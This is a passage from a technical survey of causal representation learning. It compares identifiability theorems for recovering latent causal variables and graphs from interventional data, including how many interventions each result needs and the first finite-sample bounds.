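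With soft interventions, the learner recovers only the transitive closure of the graph, and each intervention on a variable with parents must change how that variable depends on its parents. Buchholz and colleagues show that any graph fits the data if every intervention changes only the noise. They also show that the identifiability result fails if the noise can have any distribution, and that do-interventions do not identify the variables even up to a linear map. A type of intervention that works for polynomial mixing can therefore fail when the mixing function is less restricted.

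To estimate the model, they trained neural networks whose last layer has the quadratic form above to tell observational samples from interventional ones. With five latent variables, 20 observed ones and 10,000 samples per environment, the estimated variables had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones. The estimated graphs had 1.8 errors on average, and the true graphs had ten arrows. On images of ten balls, with 20 latent coordinates, the correlation was 0.89 and the graph had 11 errors, compared with about 37 for a graph with no arrows. The interventions in these experiments also shifted the means. The theorem still holds without shifts, but training often failed to find the right solution.

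### One soft intervention with nonlinear causal relations

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, combine polynomial mixing with soft interventions. They first give an example where soft interventions do not reveal even the causal order. Let $Z_1 = \nu_1$ and $Z_2 = Z_1 + \nu_2$, with standard Gaussian noise, and let each of two interventions raise the mean of one noise term by 1. Define $W_1 = Z_2$ and $W_2 = Z_2 - Z_1$. Then $W_2 = \nu_2$ and $W_1 = W_2 + \nu_1$, so a model with the arrow $W_2 \to W_1$ fits all three environments with the same kind of interventions.

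The alternative works because subtracting $Z_1$ from $Z_2$ removes the effect of the intervention on $Z_1$. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that no such linear combination removes an intervention's effect on the target's most upstream children. This assumption rules out every linear latent model with a causal link but allows many nonlinear ones. For example, if $Z_2 = \beta Z_1^2 + \nu_2$ and an intervention changes the variance of $Z_1$, the mean of $Z_2 + cZ_1$ changes for every $c$.

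Under this assumption, at least one soft intervention per variable identifies the transitive closure of the graph and which environments share a target. Identifying the exact graph requires a further condition. This condition fails, for example, if $Z_1$ causes $Z_2$ and $Z_3 = (Z_1 + Z_2)^2 + \nu_3$, because replacing $Z_2$ with $Z_1 + Z_2$ makes the arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_3$ unnecessary. Even with the exact graph, a recovered variable may be mixed with some of its causes, as in linear models.

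The recovered model can still predict the effect of combining two interventions with different targets. Zhang and colleagues tested this on cells in which researchers had activated one or two of 105 genes. They trained a variational autoencoder on untreated cells and single-gene interventions, then used it to predict the effects of 112 gene pairs excluded from training. The average $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was 0.98 over all 5,000 measured genes and 0.88 over the 20 most affected, although the model generated the wrong group of cells for some pairs.

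Good predictions for pairs are weak evidence that the model found the true programmes. If interventions 1 and 2 act on different latent variables, the factors that they leave alone cancel, and

$$p^{(1,2)}(x) = \frac{p^{(1)}(x)\,p^{(2)}(x)}{p^{(0)}(x)}.$$

Everything on the right concerns observed variables, and Varici and colleagues show that a learner can make such predictions without recovering any latent variables.

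### Why a second perfect intervention helps

Neither the polynomial nor the Gaussian assumption is necessary if the learner has two different perfect interventions on each variable. Let $q_i$ and $\tilde q_i$ be the densities of $Z_i$ under the two. Every other factor in the latent density is the same in both environments and cancels, as does the change of volume caused by $f$. The comparison leaves

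$$\frac{p^{(k)}(x)}{p^{(l)}(x)} = \frac{q_i(z_i)}{\tilde q_i(z_i)},$$

which depends on the target alone. If the learner compared one perfect intervention with the observational data, the denominator would be $p_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$, and the ratio would also depend on the target's parents.

Suppose arrest, $Z_2$, has mean 0 under one drug and mean 1 under another, with variance 1 under both. The logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second is $\tfrac12 - Z_2$, so it gives each cell's arrest level whatever the mixing function is. In general, a rival model must reproduce the ratio as a function of one of its own variables, $\hat Z_i$. If the ratio is strictly increasing or decreasing in $Z_i$ and in $\hat Z_i$, then $\hat Z_i$ must be an invertible function of $Z_i$.

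Von Kügelgen and colleagues used this argument to prove that one pair of perfect interventions per variable identifies each variable up to an invertible function, for any number of variables. The learner must know which environments form a pair, but not which variable each pair targets. They need no observational data set, so $K = 2d$, or 20 dishes for ten programmes. They recover the exact graph by assuming faithfulness, meaning that the latent variables have no independences beyond those that the graph implies.

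The two interventions must differ almost everywhere, a condition that Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Component Analysis*, call interventional discrepancy. In their example of what can go wrong without it, two independent latent variables have distributions with flat stretches, so the joint density is constant inside one square in every environment. A rival model can rotate the points within a circle inside that square, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the circle's edge. This mixes the variables but leaves every distribution unchanged.

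With soft interventions, even the ratio between two environments with the same target can depend on the target's parents. According to Varici and colleagues, Jin and Syrgkanis showed in 2023 that known pairs of soft interventions still identify the exact graph, but each recovered variable may be mixed with its surrounding parents.

For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that one perfect intervention on each, plus observational data, is enough. If $Z_1$ causes $Z_2$, then $Z_1$ has no parents, so comparing the data from its intervention with the observational data isolates it. The intervention on $Z_2$ makes the two variables independent, which removes any trace of $Z_1$ from the recovered $Z_2$. But the learner doesn't know which variable each intervention targets, and a rival model might swap them.

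A genericity condition rules out the swap. Let

$$r = \frac{q_2(z_2)}{p_2(z_2 \mid z_1)}.$$

In a rival model with swapped intervention targets, $r$ would be a function of the variable without parents, and the intervention on $Z_1$ would appear to act on the other variable. That intervention would therefore leave the distribution of $r$ unchanged. The condition requires the distribution to change, which von Kügelgen and colleagues argue it does unless the mechanisms are fine-tuned to each other. The condition fails, for example, if $Z_2 = aZ_1 + \nu_2$ with standard Gaussian noise $\nu_2$, the intervention on $Z_2$ centres it at zero, and the intervention on $Z_1$ moves its mean from 1 to $-1$ without changing its variance. Reversing the signs of $Z_1$ and $\nu_2$ then turns the environment without interventions into the one with the intervention on $Z_1$, and $r$ stays the same.

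They tested the two-variable case on 50 simulated models by fitting a separate neural network for each possible graph and choice of intervention targets. In most cases the network with the correct graph and targets fitted new data best, and it recovered the variables almost perfectly. They also approximately recovered three variables from one intervention on each, although the theorem for three variables requires two on each.

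### Score differences

*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know which environments form a pair. Its method compares score functions, $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, as the same group's *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) did for linear mixing.

The log-density of the latent variables is a sum with one term per variable, $\sum_i \log p_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$. An intervention on $Z_i$ changes only one of these terms, which involves only $Z_i$ and its parents. The difference between the scores of the two environments is therefore zero in every other coordinate. For the chain from stress to arrest to ribosome production, the differences have this pattern:

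| Environments compared | Stress | Arrest | Ribosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational, intervention on stress | nonzero | 0 | 0 |
| Observational, intervention on arrest | nonzero | nonzero | 0 |
| Observational, intervention on ribosomes | 0 | nonzero | nonzero |
| Two perfect interventions on arrest | 0 | nonzero | 0 |

The first three rows also reveal the graph, since the nonzero entries are the target and its parents.

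A wrong set of latent variables generally gives fewer zeros. For the two drugs that act on arrest, the log-ratio $\tfrac12 - Z_2$ has the gradient $(0, -1)$ in the coordinates $(Z_1, Z_2)$. In a rival model with $W_2 = Z_2 + cZ_1$, the same log-ratio is $\tfrac12 - W_2 + cZ_1$, and its gradient is $(c, -1)$. The learner can therefore search for the latent variables that make the score differences as sparse as possible. It does not have to estimate new scores for every candidate, because

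$$s^{(k)}_{\hat Z}(\hat z) - s^{(l)}_{\hat Z}(\hat z) = J(\hat z)^{\top}\big[s^{(k)}_X(x) - s^{(l)}_X(x)\big],$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the candidate mixing function. It estimates the scores of $X$ once per environment and then only has to vary $J$.

If the learner does not know the pairs, the algorithm of Varıcı and colleagues tries every way of matching the first set of $d$ environments with the second. A wrong matching cannot both give one nonzero entry per pair and satisfy the constraints from comparing each environment with the observational data. This version therefore needs $2d$ interventional environments and an observational one, but no faithfulness assumption. The search can require a lot of computation, since ten variables have over 3.6 million possible matchings. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) also recovers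 the full graph without known pairs, using third derivatives of the log-density, but its assumptions exclude latent models that are linear in every environment.

Varıcı and colleagues tested only the version with known pairs, and they gave the learner the form of the mixing function, so it had to estimate only a matrix. With five latent variables and exact scores, the error in the recovered variables was 3% to 4%, and the graph was almost always right. When they estimated the scores from 100 samples, the error was about as large as the variables, and the recovered graph had four to five errors, while the true graph had five arrows on average. Acartürk and colleagues later derived bounds on the number of samples that score-based methods need.

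### Which counts are necessary

Liang and colleagues prove that $d$ single-node interventions are necessary with unrestricted mixing, even if the learner already knows the causal graph and every target. With that knowledge, one perfect intervention per variable is sufficient. A learner who knows neither the graph nor the targets also needs at least $d$ interventions, so the minimum for unrestricted models lies between $d$ and $2d$. For two variables, the genericity condition lowers the minimum to $d$. For three or more, none of these papers proves that a second intervention per variable is necessary, although *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) describes pairs of interventions as the typical assumption in nonparametric work.

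The lower bound of $d$ interventions from Squires and colleagues also applies to the Gaussian model of Buchholz and colleagues, which includes linear mixing as a special case. Buchholz and colleagues show that $d-2$ interventions are not enough even to recover the latent variables up to a linear map, but whether $d-1$ are enough remains open. The substitution used for linear models also gives a worst-case lower bound of $d$ for do-interventions with polynomial mixing. The bound does not apply to the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose assumptions exclude linear causal links, so the number of interventions they use is known to be sufficient but not known to be necessary.

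The table gives the number of single-node interventions per latent variable. All the results with one intervention per variable also use observational data.

| Work | Count | Mixing | Latent model | Intervention | What is recovered | Count proved necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kivva and colleagues | 0 | piecewise affine | Gaussian mixture | none | variables up to an affine map; up to order, scale and shift if independent within groups | not applicable |
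| Ahuja and colleagues | 0 | polynomial | bounded, rectangular support | none | variables up to order, scale and shift | not applicable |
| Ahuja and colleagues | 1 | polynomial | almost any | do | variables up to order, scale and shift | yes, in the worst case |
| Buchholz and colleagues | 1 | general | linear Gaussian | perfect | variables up to order and scale; exact graph | yes, in the worst case |
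| Buchholz and colleagues | 1 | general | linear Gaussian | soft, not only noise | transitive closure | yes, in the worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | polynomial | nonlinear | soft | transitive closure; exact graph under a further condition | no |
| Liang and colleagues | 1 | general | general, known graph | perfect, known targets | variables up to invertible functions | yes |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | 1, for $d=2$ | general | general, with genericity | perfect | variables up to order and invertible functions; exact graph | yes |
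| von Kügelgen and colleagues | 2 | general | general, with faithfulness | perfect, known pairs | variables up to order and invertible functions; exact graph | no |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | 2 | general | general | soft, known pairs | exact graph; variables mixed with surrounding parents | no |
| Varıcı and colleagues | 2, plus observational data | general | general | perfect, unknown pairs | variables up to order and invertible functions; exact graph | no |

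## Environments that change several variables at once, 2023 to 2026

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object that the single-node results rely on interventions on individual latent variables to identify those variables, but a learner cannot target a variable before identifying it. For example, a laboratory that has not yet identified the gene programmes cannot choose a drug that acts on exactly one of them. Even an experimenter who could target a single variable might be unable to cut it off from its causes. Psychological treatments tend to change several mental states at once, and Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* that perturbations in genomics have off-target effects on other genes.

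Several theorems from 2023 on no longer need each environment to change only one latent variable. They require the environments as a group to differ from one another in enough ways, and how much difference is enough depends on the mixing function and the kind of intervention.

### Linear models in general environments

Jin and Syrgkanis assume linear mixing and linear causal relations, but let every causal weight and noise variance change between environments. No environment has to be observational. They assume the graph stays the same, so no arrow may vanish in any environment. At most one noise term may be Gaussian, and each term's distribution must keep the same shape in every environment and differ in shape from the others.

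Under these assumptions, $d$ environments are enough to recover the graph exactly if the weights vary enough between environments. For a variable with $m$ parents, the $m$ incoming weights in each environment form a point in $m$-dimensional space, and these points must not all lie in one hyperplane. With one parent, this means the weight must change at least once, and with two parents, the points must not all lie on a line. Weights drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability one if there are at least $m+1$ environments.

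The chain from stress ($Z_1$) to arrest ($Z_2$) to ribosome production ($Z_3$) shows how the method works. In each environment, independent component analysis recovers the noise terms as combinations of the observed variables. Suppose that in two environments these combinations equal:

| Noise term | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | $Z_1$ | $Z_1$ |
| Arrest | $Z_2 - Z_1$ | $Z_2 - 2Z_1$ |
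| Ribosome production | $Z_3 - Z_2$ | $Z_3 - 3Z_2$ |

The learner is not given the combination of genes that gives $Z_1$, but it can match the noise terms across environments by their shapes. The stress row has the same direction twice, so stress has no parents and the learner has recovered it. The arrest row spans the plane of mixtures of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and the ribosome row spans the plane of mixtures of $Z_2$ and $Z_3$. The two planes share only the direction of $Z_2$, which gives the arrest variable.

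In general, the combinations for a variable with $m$ parents span $m+1$ dimensions. This number falls by one each time the learner projects out a parent, provided it projects them out in causal order. Jin and Syrgkanis's algorithm, LiNGCReL, uses these dimensions to work through the graph, starting with the variables that have no parents.

Two environments are enough for a chain of any length, because no variable in a chain has more than one parent. The theorem requires $d$ environments only because a variable can have up to $d-1$ parents, so a learner with fewer environments must assume that each variable has few parents. With only two environments, a variable with two parents spans a plane, just as a variable with one parent does, so it appears to have only one. A single soft intervention on ribosome production could hide the direct arrow from stress in this way.

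Changing every variable at once is an advantage because each environment then supplies new weights for all the variables, whereas a single-node intervention supplies them for only one. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that with single-node soft interventions, recovering a graph of $d$ variables takes on the order of $d^2$ environments in the worst case, when there is an arrow between every pair of variables. Their argument requires a baseline data set plus one soft intervention per arrow, or 45 interventions for ten variables.

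Their result for nonlinear models uses soft interventions with known shared targets and requires at least $m+2$ interventions on a variable with $m$ parents. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* describes it as a result about pairs of interventions, but a pair is enough only for a variable without parents.

### The surrounded-node ambiguity

In the chain, ribosome production remains ambiguous, as a variable does after a soft intervention. If $Z_3 = b_kZ_2 + \nu_3$ in environment $k$, then for almost every $c$ the mixture $Z_3 + cZ_2$ fits equally well, with weight $b_k + c$ instead of $b_k$.

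The same substitution fails for arrest. If $W_2 = Z_2 + cZ_1$ replaces $Z_2$, the equation for ribosome production becomes

$$Z_3 = b_kW_2 - cb_kZ_1 + \nu_3.$$

Stress now has a direct arrow to ribosome production. The two weights are always in the ratio $1 : -c$, so the points they form lie on a line, which violates the diversity condition. But if the true graph already had an arrow from stress to ribosome production, the substitution would only change that arrow's weight. Arrest would then be as ambiguous as ribosome production.

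Jin and Syrgkanis call this the surrounded-node ambiguity. A recovered variable may contain any of its surrounding parents, which are the parents that also directly cause all its children. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity cannot be removed in their setting, for the same reason as in the example. If $Z_j$ is a surrounding parent of $Z_i$, it already appears in the equations for $Z_i$ and all the children of $Z_i$, so replacing $Z_i$ with $Z_i + cZ_j$ changes some weights but adds no arrow. Only finitely many values of $c$ would make a weight zero in some environment, and another model can have any other value.

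This argument holds for any number of environments, and also when each environment is a soft intervention on one variable. A perfect intervention that cut the arrow from $Z_j$ to $Z_i$ would rule out the rival, but the assumption that no arrow vanishes excludes such interventions. The ambiguity affects every graph that has an arrow, because such a graph has a variable with a parent but no children, and all the parents of a childless variable count as surrounding.

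Jin and Syrgkanis tested LiNGCReL on 100 random models with five latent variables, 30 with eight, and 30 with ten, using $d$ environments. It recovered the exact graph in about 80% of the models of each size. Apart from the surrounded-node ambiguity, the median error in the latent variables was below 1%. Estimates of variables with surrounding parents were often far from the true variables, as the theory predicts. For five latent variables, LiNGCReL worked equally well when the same total number of samples was spread over 20 environments instead of five.

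The simulation drew all the weights afresh in every environment, which made the conditions favourable. Even so, the results depended heavily on the threshold below which the algorithm treats a singular value as zero. The best threshold was 0.15, but a laboratory would not have the true graph to tune it against.

### Recreating single-node interventions

Varici and colleagues assume linear mixing but allow nonlinear causal relations and Gaussian noise. Their target matrix $D$ has a row for each latent variable and a column for each interventional environment. An entry is 1 if the environment changes the variable and 0 otherwise. The learner does not know $D$. The diversity condition is that $D$ has rank $d$, which requires at least $d$ interventional environments. The learner also needs an observational data set.

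Let $q_i$ be the changed mechanism of $Z_i$ and $p_i$ the original one. The difference in scores between environment $k$ and the observational data is a sum over the targets:

$$s^{(k)} - s^{(0)} = \sum_{i \in I(k)} \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \nabla \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Each $\delta_i$ is the score difference that a single-node intervention on $Z_i$ would have produced. Suppose one drug changes stress and arrest, another changes arrest and ribosome production, and a third changes stress and ribosome production. The three score differences are $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, $\delta_2 + \delta_3$ and $\delta_1 + \delta_3$. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second leaves $2\delta_1$, so the learner obtains the effect of changing stress alone, although no drug does that. When $D$ has rank $d$, such a combination exists for every variable.

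Since $D$ is unknown, the learner has to search for these combinations:

1. Try combinations of the score differences with whole-number coefficients.
2. Keep one that points in the same direction for every observation. It isolates a variable without parents, and the direction recovers that variable.
3. Project this direction out and search again, until every variable has a place in the causal order.
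4. Try further combinations to remove arrows between variables that are not ancestor and descendant.

Step 2 assumes, as a regularity condition, that a change to a variable's mechanism, alone or combined with a change to a parent's mechanism, does not shift the score in the same direction everywhere.

The guarantees match those for single-node interventions. Soft interventions identify the transitive closure of the graph and each variable up to mixing with its ancestors. Perfect interventions identify the variables up to order and scale if the noise is additive, and also the exact graph if variables joined by an arrow remain dependent after conditioning on any set of other variables.

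The theorem requires every environment that changes $Z_i$ to change it to the same mechanism $q_i$. If two drugs both act on arrest but one weakens arrest's response to stress more than the other does, $\delta_2$ differs between the dishes and the subtraction leaves a remainder. Experiments that combine a fixed set of perturbations fit this assumption better than experiments that use a collection of unrelated drugs.

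The search can also require a lot of computation. For seven latent variables, the proof allows coefficients from $-9$ to 9, which gives almost 900 million combinations at each step. Varici and colleagues used only coefficients from $-2$ to 2 in their simulations. The table shows their results for linear Gaussian models with perfect multi-node interventions, 50 observed variables and 100,000 samples per environment.

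| Latent variables | Expected arrows in true graph | Average wrong arrows | Correlation with true variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 6.12 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 14 | 9.01 | 0.88 |

The same group's method for single-node interventions made only 0.23 errors with five latent variables and half as many samples, although the simulated models differed in other ways. Multi-node interventions therefore seem to reduce accuracy even when both kinds of intervention require the same number of environments.

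### Fixing several variables at constants

Far fewer environments are enough if interventions can fix variables at constant values. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) assumes linear mixing and do-interventions on unknown sets of targets. It places almost no restrictions on the latent causal model and requires no observational data.

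In one example with three latent variables, the first environment fixes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the second fixes $Z_1$ and $Z_3$, and the third fixes $Z_2$ and $Z_3$. The only combinations of the observed variables that stay constant are mixtures of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ in the first environment and mixtures of $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ in the second. Only multiples of $Z_1$ are constant in both, so these two environments identify $Z_1$ up to scale. The other two pairs of environments identify $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ in the same way.

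Bing and colleagues search for the representation with the fewest nonzero variances, counted over all environments. In the example, the true variables have three nonzero variances, one per environment. After the variables are mixed by the matrix they chose, all nine variances are nonzero. They prove that any representation with as few nonzero variances as the true one recovers the variables up to order and scale, if the targets form a strongly separating system. In such a system, for any two variables, at least one environment fixes the first but not the second, and at least one fixes the second but not the first.

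The reported minimum number of environments is $2\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$, which is 14 for 100 variables, but by Sperner's theorem nine are enough to strongly separate 100 variables. The lower bound of $d$ environments does not apply here because it concerns single-node interventions.

This saving depends on some combination of the measurements being exactly constant. Without measurement error, a fixed combination is constant in every sample, so $d+1$ cells per dish would be enough to find it. If silencing a programme leaves some variation, or the measurements are noisy, no combination is exactly constant. The saving also depends on linear mixing, since do-interventions fail to identify the variables under the general mixing that Buchholz and colleagues allow. The theorem guarantees recovery of the variables but not the graph, which the learner would have to find separately.

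### Why strong separation is not enough for perfect interventions

Varici and colleagues show that the result for do-interventions does not directly extend to perfect interventions, which leave their targets random. Their counterexample has two latent variables, no observational data, and one intervention on each variable, which is the smallest strongly separating system in this case.

Numbers make the problem easier to see. Let $Z_2 = Z_1 + \nu_2$, with Gaussian noise, and let $\nu_2$ have variance 6. One environment raises the variance of $Z_1$ from 1 to 4. The other makes $Z_2$ independent of $Z_1$, with variance 1. The covariance matrices of the latent variables are

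$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 10 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The variables $W_1 = Z_1 + 2Z_2$ and $W_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2$ are uncorrelated in both environments. Their variances are 60 and 10 in the first environment, and 5 and 5 in the second. The data therefore perfectly fit a model in which $W_1$ and $W_2$ are unlinked and each environment changes one of them, so the learner cannot even discover that the latent variables are linked. This problem is hard to avoid with Gaussian noise, because a change of variables can make any two covariance matrices diagonal at the same time.

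Observational data would rule out the rival, since $W_1$ and $W_2$ have covariance $-9$ without interventions. The theorem of Varici and colleagues covers this case when such data are available, because the target matrix is then the identity. The counterexample proves that a strongly separating set of perfect interventions is not enough on its own, but it leaves open whether such a set would be enough together with observational data. It also leaves open whether a logarithmic number of interventions could work for many variables, because with two variables $2\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ and $d$ are both 2.

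### General environments with nonlinear mixing

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and soft or perfect interventions on unknown sets of targets. The latent variables must have Gaussian noise, and their causal relations cannot be linear in every environment.

The method uses the Markov network of the latent variables, an undirected graph that joins two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. Earlier work from 2024, which shares several authors with this paper, had shown how to recover this network from changes in the second derivatives of the log-density. Third derivatives add the direction of the arrows. With additive Gaussian noise, a childless variable $Z_i$ enters the log-density only through

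$$-\frac{(z_i - f_i(z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}))^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $z_i$ gives a constant, so any further derivative is zero. A variable with children also appears inside their nonlinear functions, where its third derivatives are generally not zero. The learner can therefore find a variable with no children, read off its parents from the network, set it aside and repeat.

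This recovers the exact graph, and each recovered variable is a function of the true variable and its surrounding parents. The conference version claimed a smaller ambiguity than Jin and Syrgkanis's, but the revised version withdraws this claim because the two ambiguities are equivalent.

The cost is the number of environments. Each derivative that can change is another unknown, and the environments must change all of them in independent ways. If the Markov network has $e$ links and $t$ triangles, and the causal graph has $s$ childless variables, the paper puts the number of environments at

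$$3d + 3e + t - 2s + 1,$$

compared with $2d + e + 1$ for recovering the Markov network alone. The chain of three programmes would need 14 environments. The paper's main simulations also used three latent variables, and the recovered variables matched the theory, with only the childless variable visibly mixed with its parent.

### Whether the number of environments fell

For ten latent variables, the counts compare as follows. They include the observational data set where a theorem requires one.

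| Work | Environments | Data sets | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | single-node, perfect | 11 | variables up to order and scale; exact graph |
| Varici and colleagues | multi-node, perfect | 11 | variables up to order and scale; exact graph |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | general, linear, non-Gaussian | 10 | exact graph; variables mixed with surrounding parents |
| Bing and colleagues | multi-node, do | 5 | variables up to order and scale |
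| *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | general, nonlinear | 56 for a chain, about 280 if all variables are linked | exact graph; functions of each variable and its surrounding parents |

Allowing interventions to have several targets made the required environments much more realistic, but it hardly lowered their number when the targets stayed random. For non-Gaussian linear models, far fewer than $d$ environments can suffice only if the learner can assume that every variable has few parents. Do-interventions reduced the number to a logarithm of $d$, but they require holding the targets exactly constant. None of these theorems proves that random multi-node interventions require $d$ environments. Varici and colleagues left the necessary conditions open, and Lee and colleagues later obtained a logarithmic number with finite samples.

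## The first sample-size bounds, 2022 to 2026

Identifiability alone does not give a laboratory an estimate. Identifiability proofs often rely on the exact rank of a matrix, which sampling error makes hard to determine. This is a serious problem when a causal link is weak.

Suppose, to leave mixing aside for a moment, that the laboratory can measure stress and arrest directly. Arrest depends weakly on stress, $Z_2 = 0.2Z_1 + \nu_2$, and both noise terms have variance 1. A perfect intervention on arrest cuts the link and lowers the variance of $Z_2$ to 1/4. The difference between the two precision matrices is

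$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{bmatrix} -0.04 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 3 \end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 3.01 and $-0.053$. The rank is 2, so arrest has a parent, but the only evidence for this is the small second eigenvalue. With 1,000 cells per dish, the sampling error in that eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which hides the link. The laboratory would need about 6,000 cells per dish before the eigenvalue was twice its standard error. If the link were half as strong, the eigenvalue would shrink to $-0.013$ and the laboratory would need 16 times as many cells.

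An estimator needs a threshold below which it treats an eigenvalue as zero. The threshold must be larger than the noise and smaller than the weakest real signal, and with too few samples no such threshold exists. A finite-sample theorem must bound how fast the noise shrinks as the sample size grows and how weak the signal can be.

### Soft interventions with linear mixing

The 2024 analysis by Acartürk and colleagues covers linear mixing and almost any causal relations among the latent variables, provided the densities are smooth and positive everywhere. The data are $N$ observational samples and $N$ samples from each of $d$ environments. Each environment applies a soft intervention to a different latent variable, and the targets are unknown. An intervention must affect the target and each of its parents in distinct ways, as in the infinite-sample theory for this model.

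The theorems give two guarantees, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- The estimated graph has the same transitive closure as the true graph, up to the order of the variables.
- Each recovered variable is a mixture of one target and its parents, plus an error. The matrix of unwanted weights on other variables has norm at most $\epsilon$.

Earlier results for this setting allowed a recovered variable to include any of the target's ancestors, so allowing only its parents is an improvement even with unlimited data. But the definition sets no minimum weight for the target itself, so a "recovered" arrest variable could technically be a pure copy of stress, although a randomly chosen mixture would almost never be.

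The method relies on score differences. Let $\Delta_k(x)$ be the score in environment $k$ minus the score in the observational data, and let

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_k(X)\,\Delta_k(X)^{\top}\big],$$

averaged over the observational distribution. Write $h_j$ again for the vector of weights that computes $Z_j$ from $X$. The column space of $R_k$ contains only combinations of the vectors $h_j$ for the target and its parents. Three algorithms use this fact:

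1. To find the causal order, apply the leave-one-out test of Varici and colleagues to the sum of the matrices $R_k$. The rank falls by one only if the target of the omitted environment has no children. Set that target aside and repeat.
2. To find the graph, take an earlier and a later variable in this order. Omit the environments of the earlier variable and of any descendants already found for it, and add up the remaining matrices as far as the later variable. If the earlier variable's direction is still present, draw an arrow to the later variable and to everything downstream of it.
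3. To recover the variables, pick any unit vector $v$ in the column space of each $R_k$ and compute $v^{\top}X$.

When the matrices are estimated, the learner keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold $\eta$. This threshold must be below $\eta^*$, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of any sum of the true $R_k$. The learner doesn't know $\eta^*$, but Acartürk and colleagues point out that the first algorithm can work without it. When $t$ variables remain, every sum has rank $t$ or $t-1$, so the learner can omit the environment whose removal gives the smallest $t$-th eigenvalue.

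The second algorithm also needs a threshold $\gamma$ to decide whether two subspaces are orthogonal. The paper requires $\gamma$ to be below the smallest value of $\|h_i\|\,\|b_i\|$, where $b_i$ is the $i$-th column of $B$. This bound appears to be the reciprocal of the correct one. Since $h_i^{\top}b_i = 1$, the product $\|h_i\|\,\|b_i\|$ is at least 1, while the quantity the algorithm compares with $\gamma$ is at most 1. The derivation inverts a subset of the columns of $B$ in a way that is not generally valid.

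For example, the product is about 3.16 for both variables in the two-variable mixing matrix from Squires and colleagues. If the variables were unlinked, the algorithm's test statistic would be the reciprocal, 0.32. The paper suggests a threshold of about a quarter of the limit, or 0.79 here, so the algorithm would add a false arrow even with unlimited data. Replacing the product with its reciprocal repairs the proof. The corrected limit, $\gamma^*$, is small when two programmes affect nearly the same genes, so the laboratory needs more cells in that case.

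### Where the fourth power comes from

Acartürk and colleagues show that $O((\log\frac1\delta)^4)$ samples per environment are enough to recover the graph, and $O((\frac1\epsilon \log\frac1\delta)^4)$ are enough to recover the variables. Both fourth powers come from the method for estimating the scores.

An average of $N$ measurements usually has an error of order $N^{-1/2}$. A score is harder to estimate without assuming a particular family of distributions. Acartürk and colleagues use a kernel estimator, which builds the score function from similarities between data points, because they knew of no other estimator with a finite-sample guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error in every score difference is at most

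$$C\,N^{-1/4}\log\frac{8d}{\delta}$$

once $N$ is large enough, where $C$ depends on the distributions and the kernel.

The rest of the proof bounds the resulting error in the graph and the variables. If the score error is small enough, the error in $R_k$ is at most proportional to it. Adding up $d$ matrices multiplies the error by at most $d$, and no eigenvalue moves by more than the error in the matrix. The estimated column space tilts away from the true one by at most the error divided by the gap between the zero and nonzero eigenvalues. Each of these bounds is proportional to the score error, so none of them changes the power of $N$.

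Correct graph recovery therefore needs a score error below something of order $\eta^*\gamma^*/d$, and recovery of the variables needs one of order $\epsilon\,\eta^*/\sqrt d$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\text{graph}} = O\!\left(\Big(\frac{d}{\eta^*\gamma^*}\log\frac d\delta\Big)^{4}\right), \qquad N_{\text{variables}} = O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon\,\eta^*}\log\frac d\delta\Big)^{4}\right),$$

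leaving out factors for the size of the score differences and of $B$. The paper's final formula for the variables counts $\epsilon$ twice, which would give an eighth power, but the theorems behind it give the fourth.

Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the second bound by 16. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% multiplies either bound by only about 3.3 for ten variables. Going from five to ten variables at 90% confidence multiplies the bound for the graph by about 25, even if $\eta^*$ and $\gamma^*$ stay the same. The number of observed variables $p$ does not matter, because without measurement error the data lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the learner can project onto it first.

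Since $C$ is unknown, a laboratory cannot use the theorem to plan how many cells it needs. For example, if $C = 1$, every score difference has a size of 1, and the thresholds take the most favourable values the definitions allow, the bound for the graph is about $3 \times 10^{13}$ cells per dish for ten programmes and 95% confidence.

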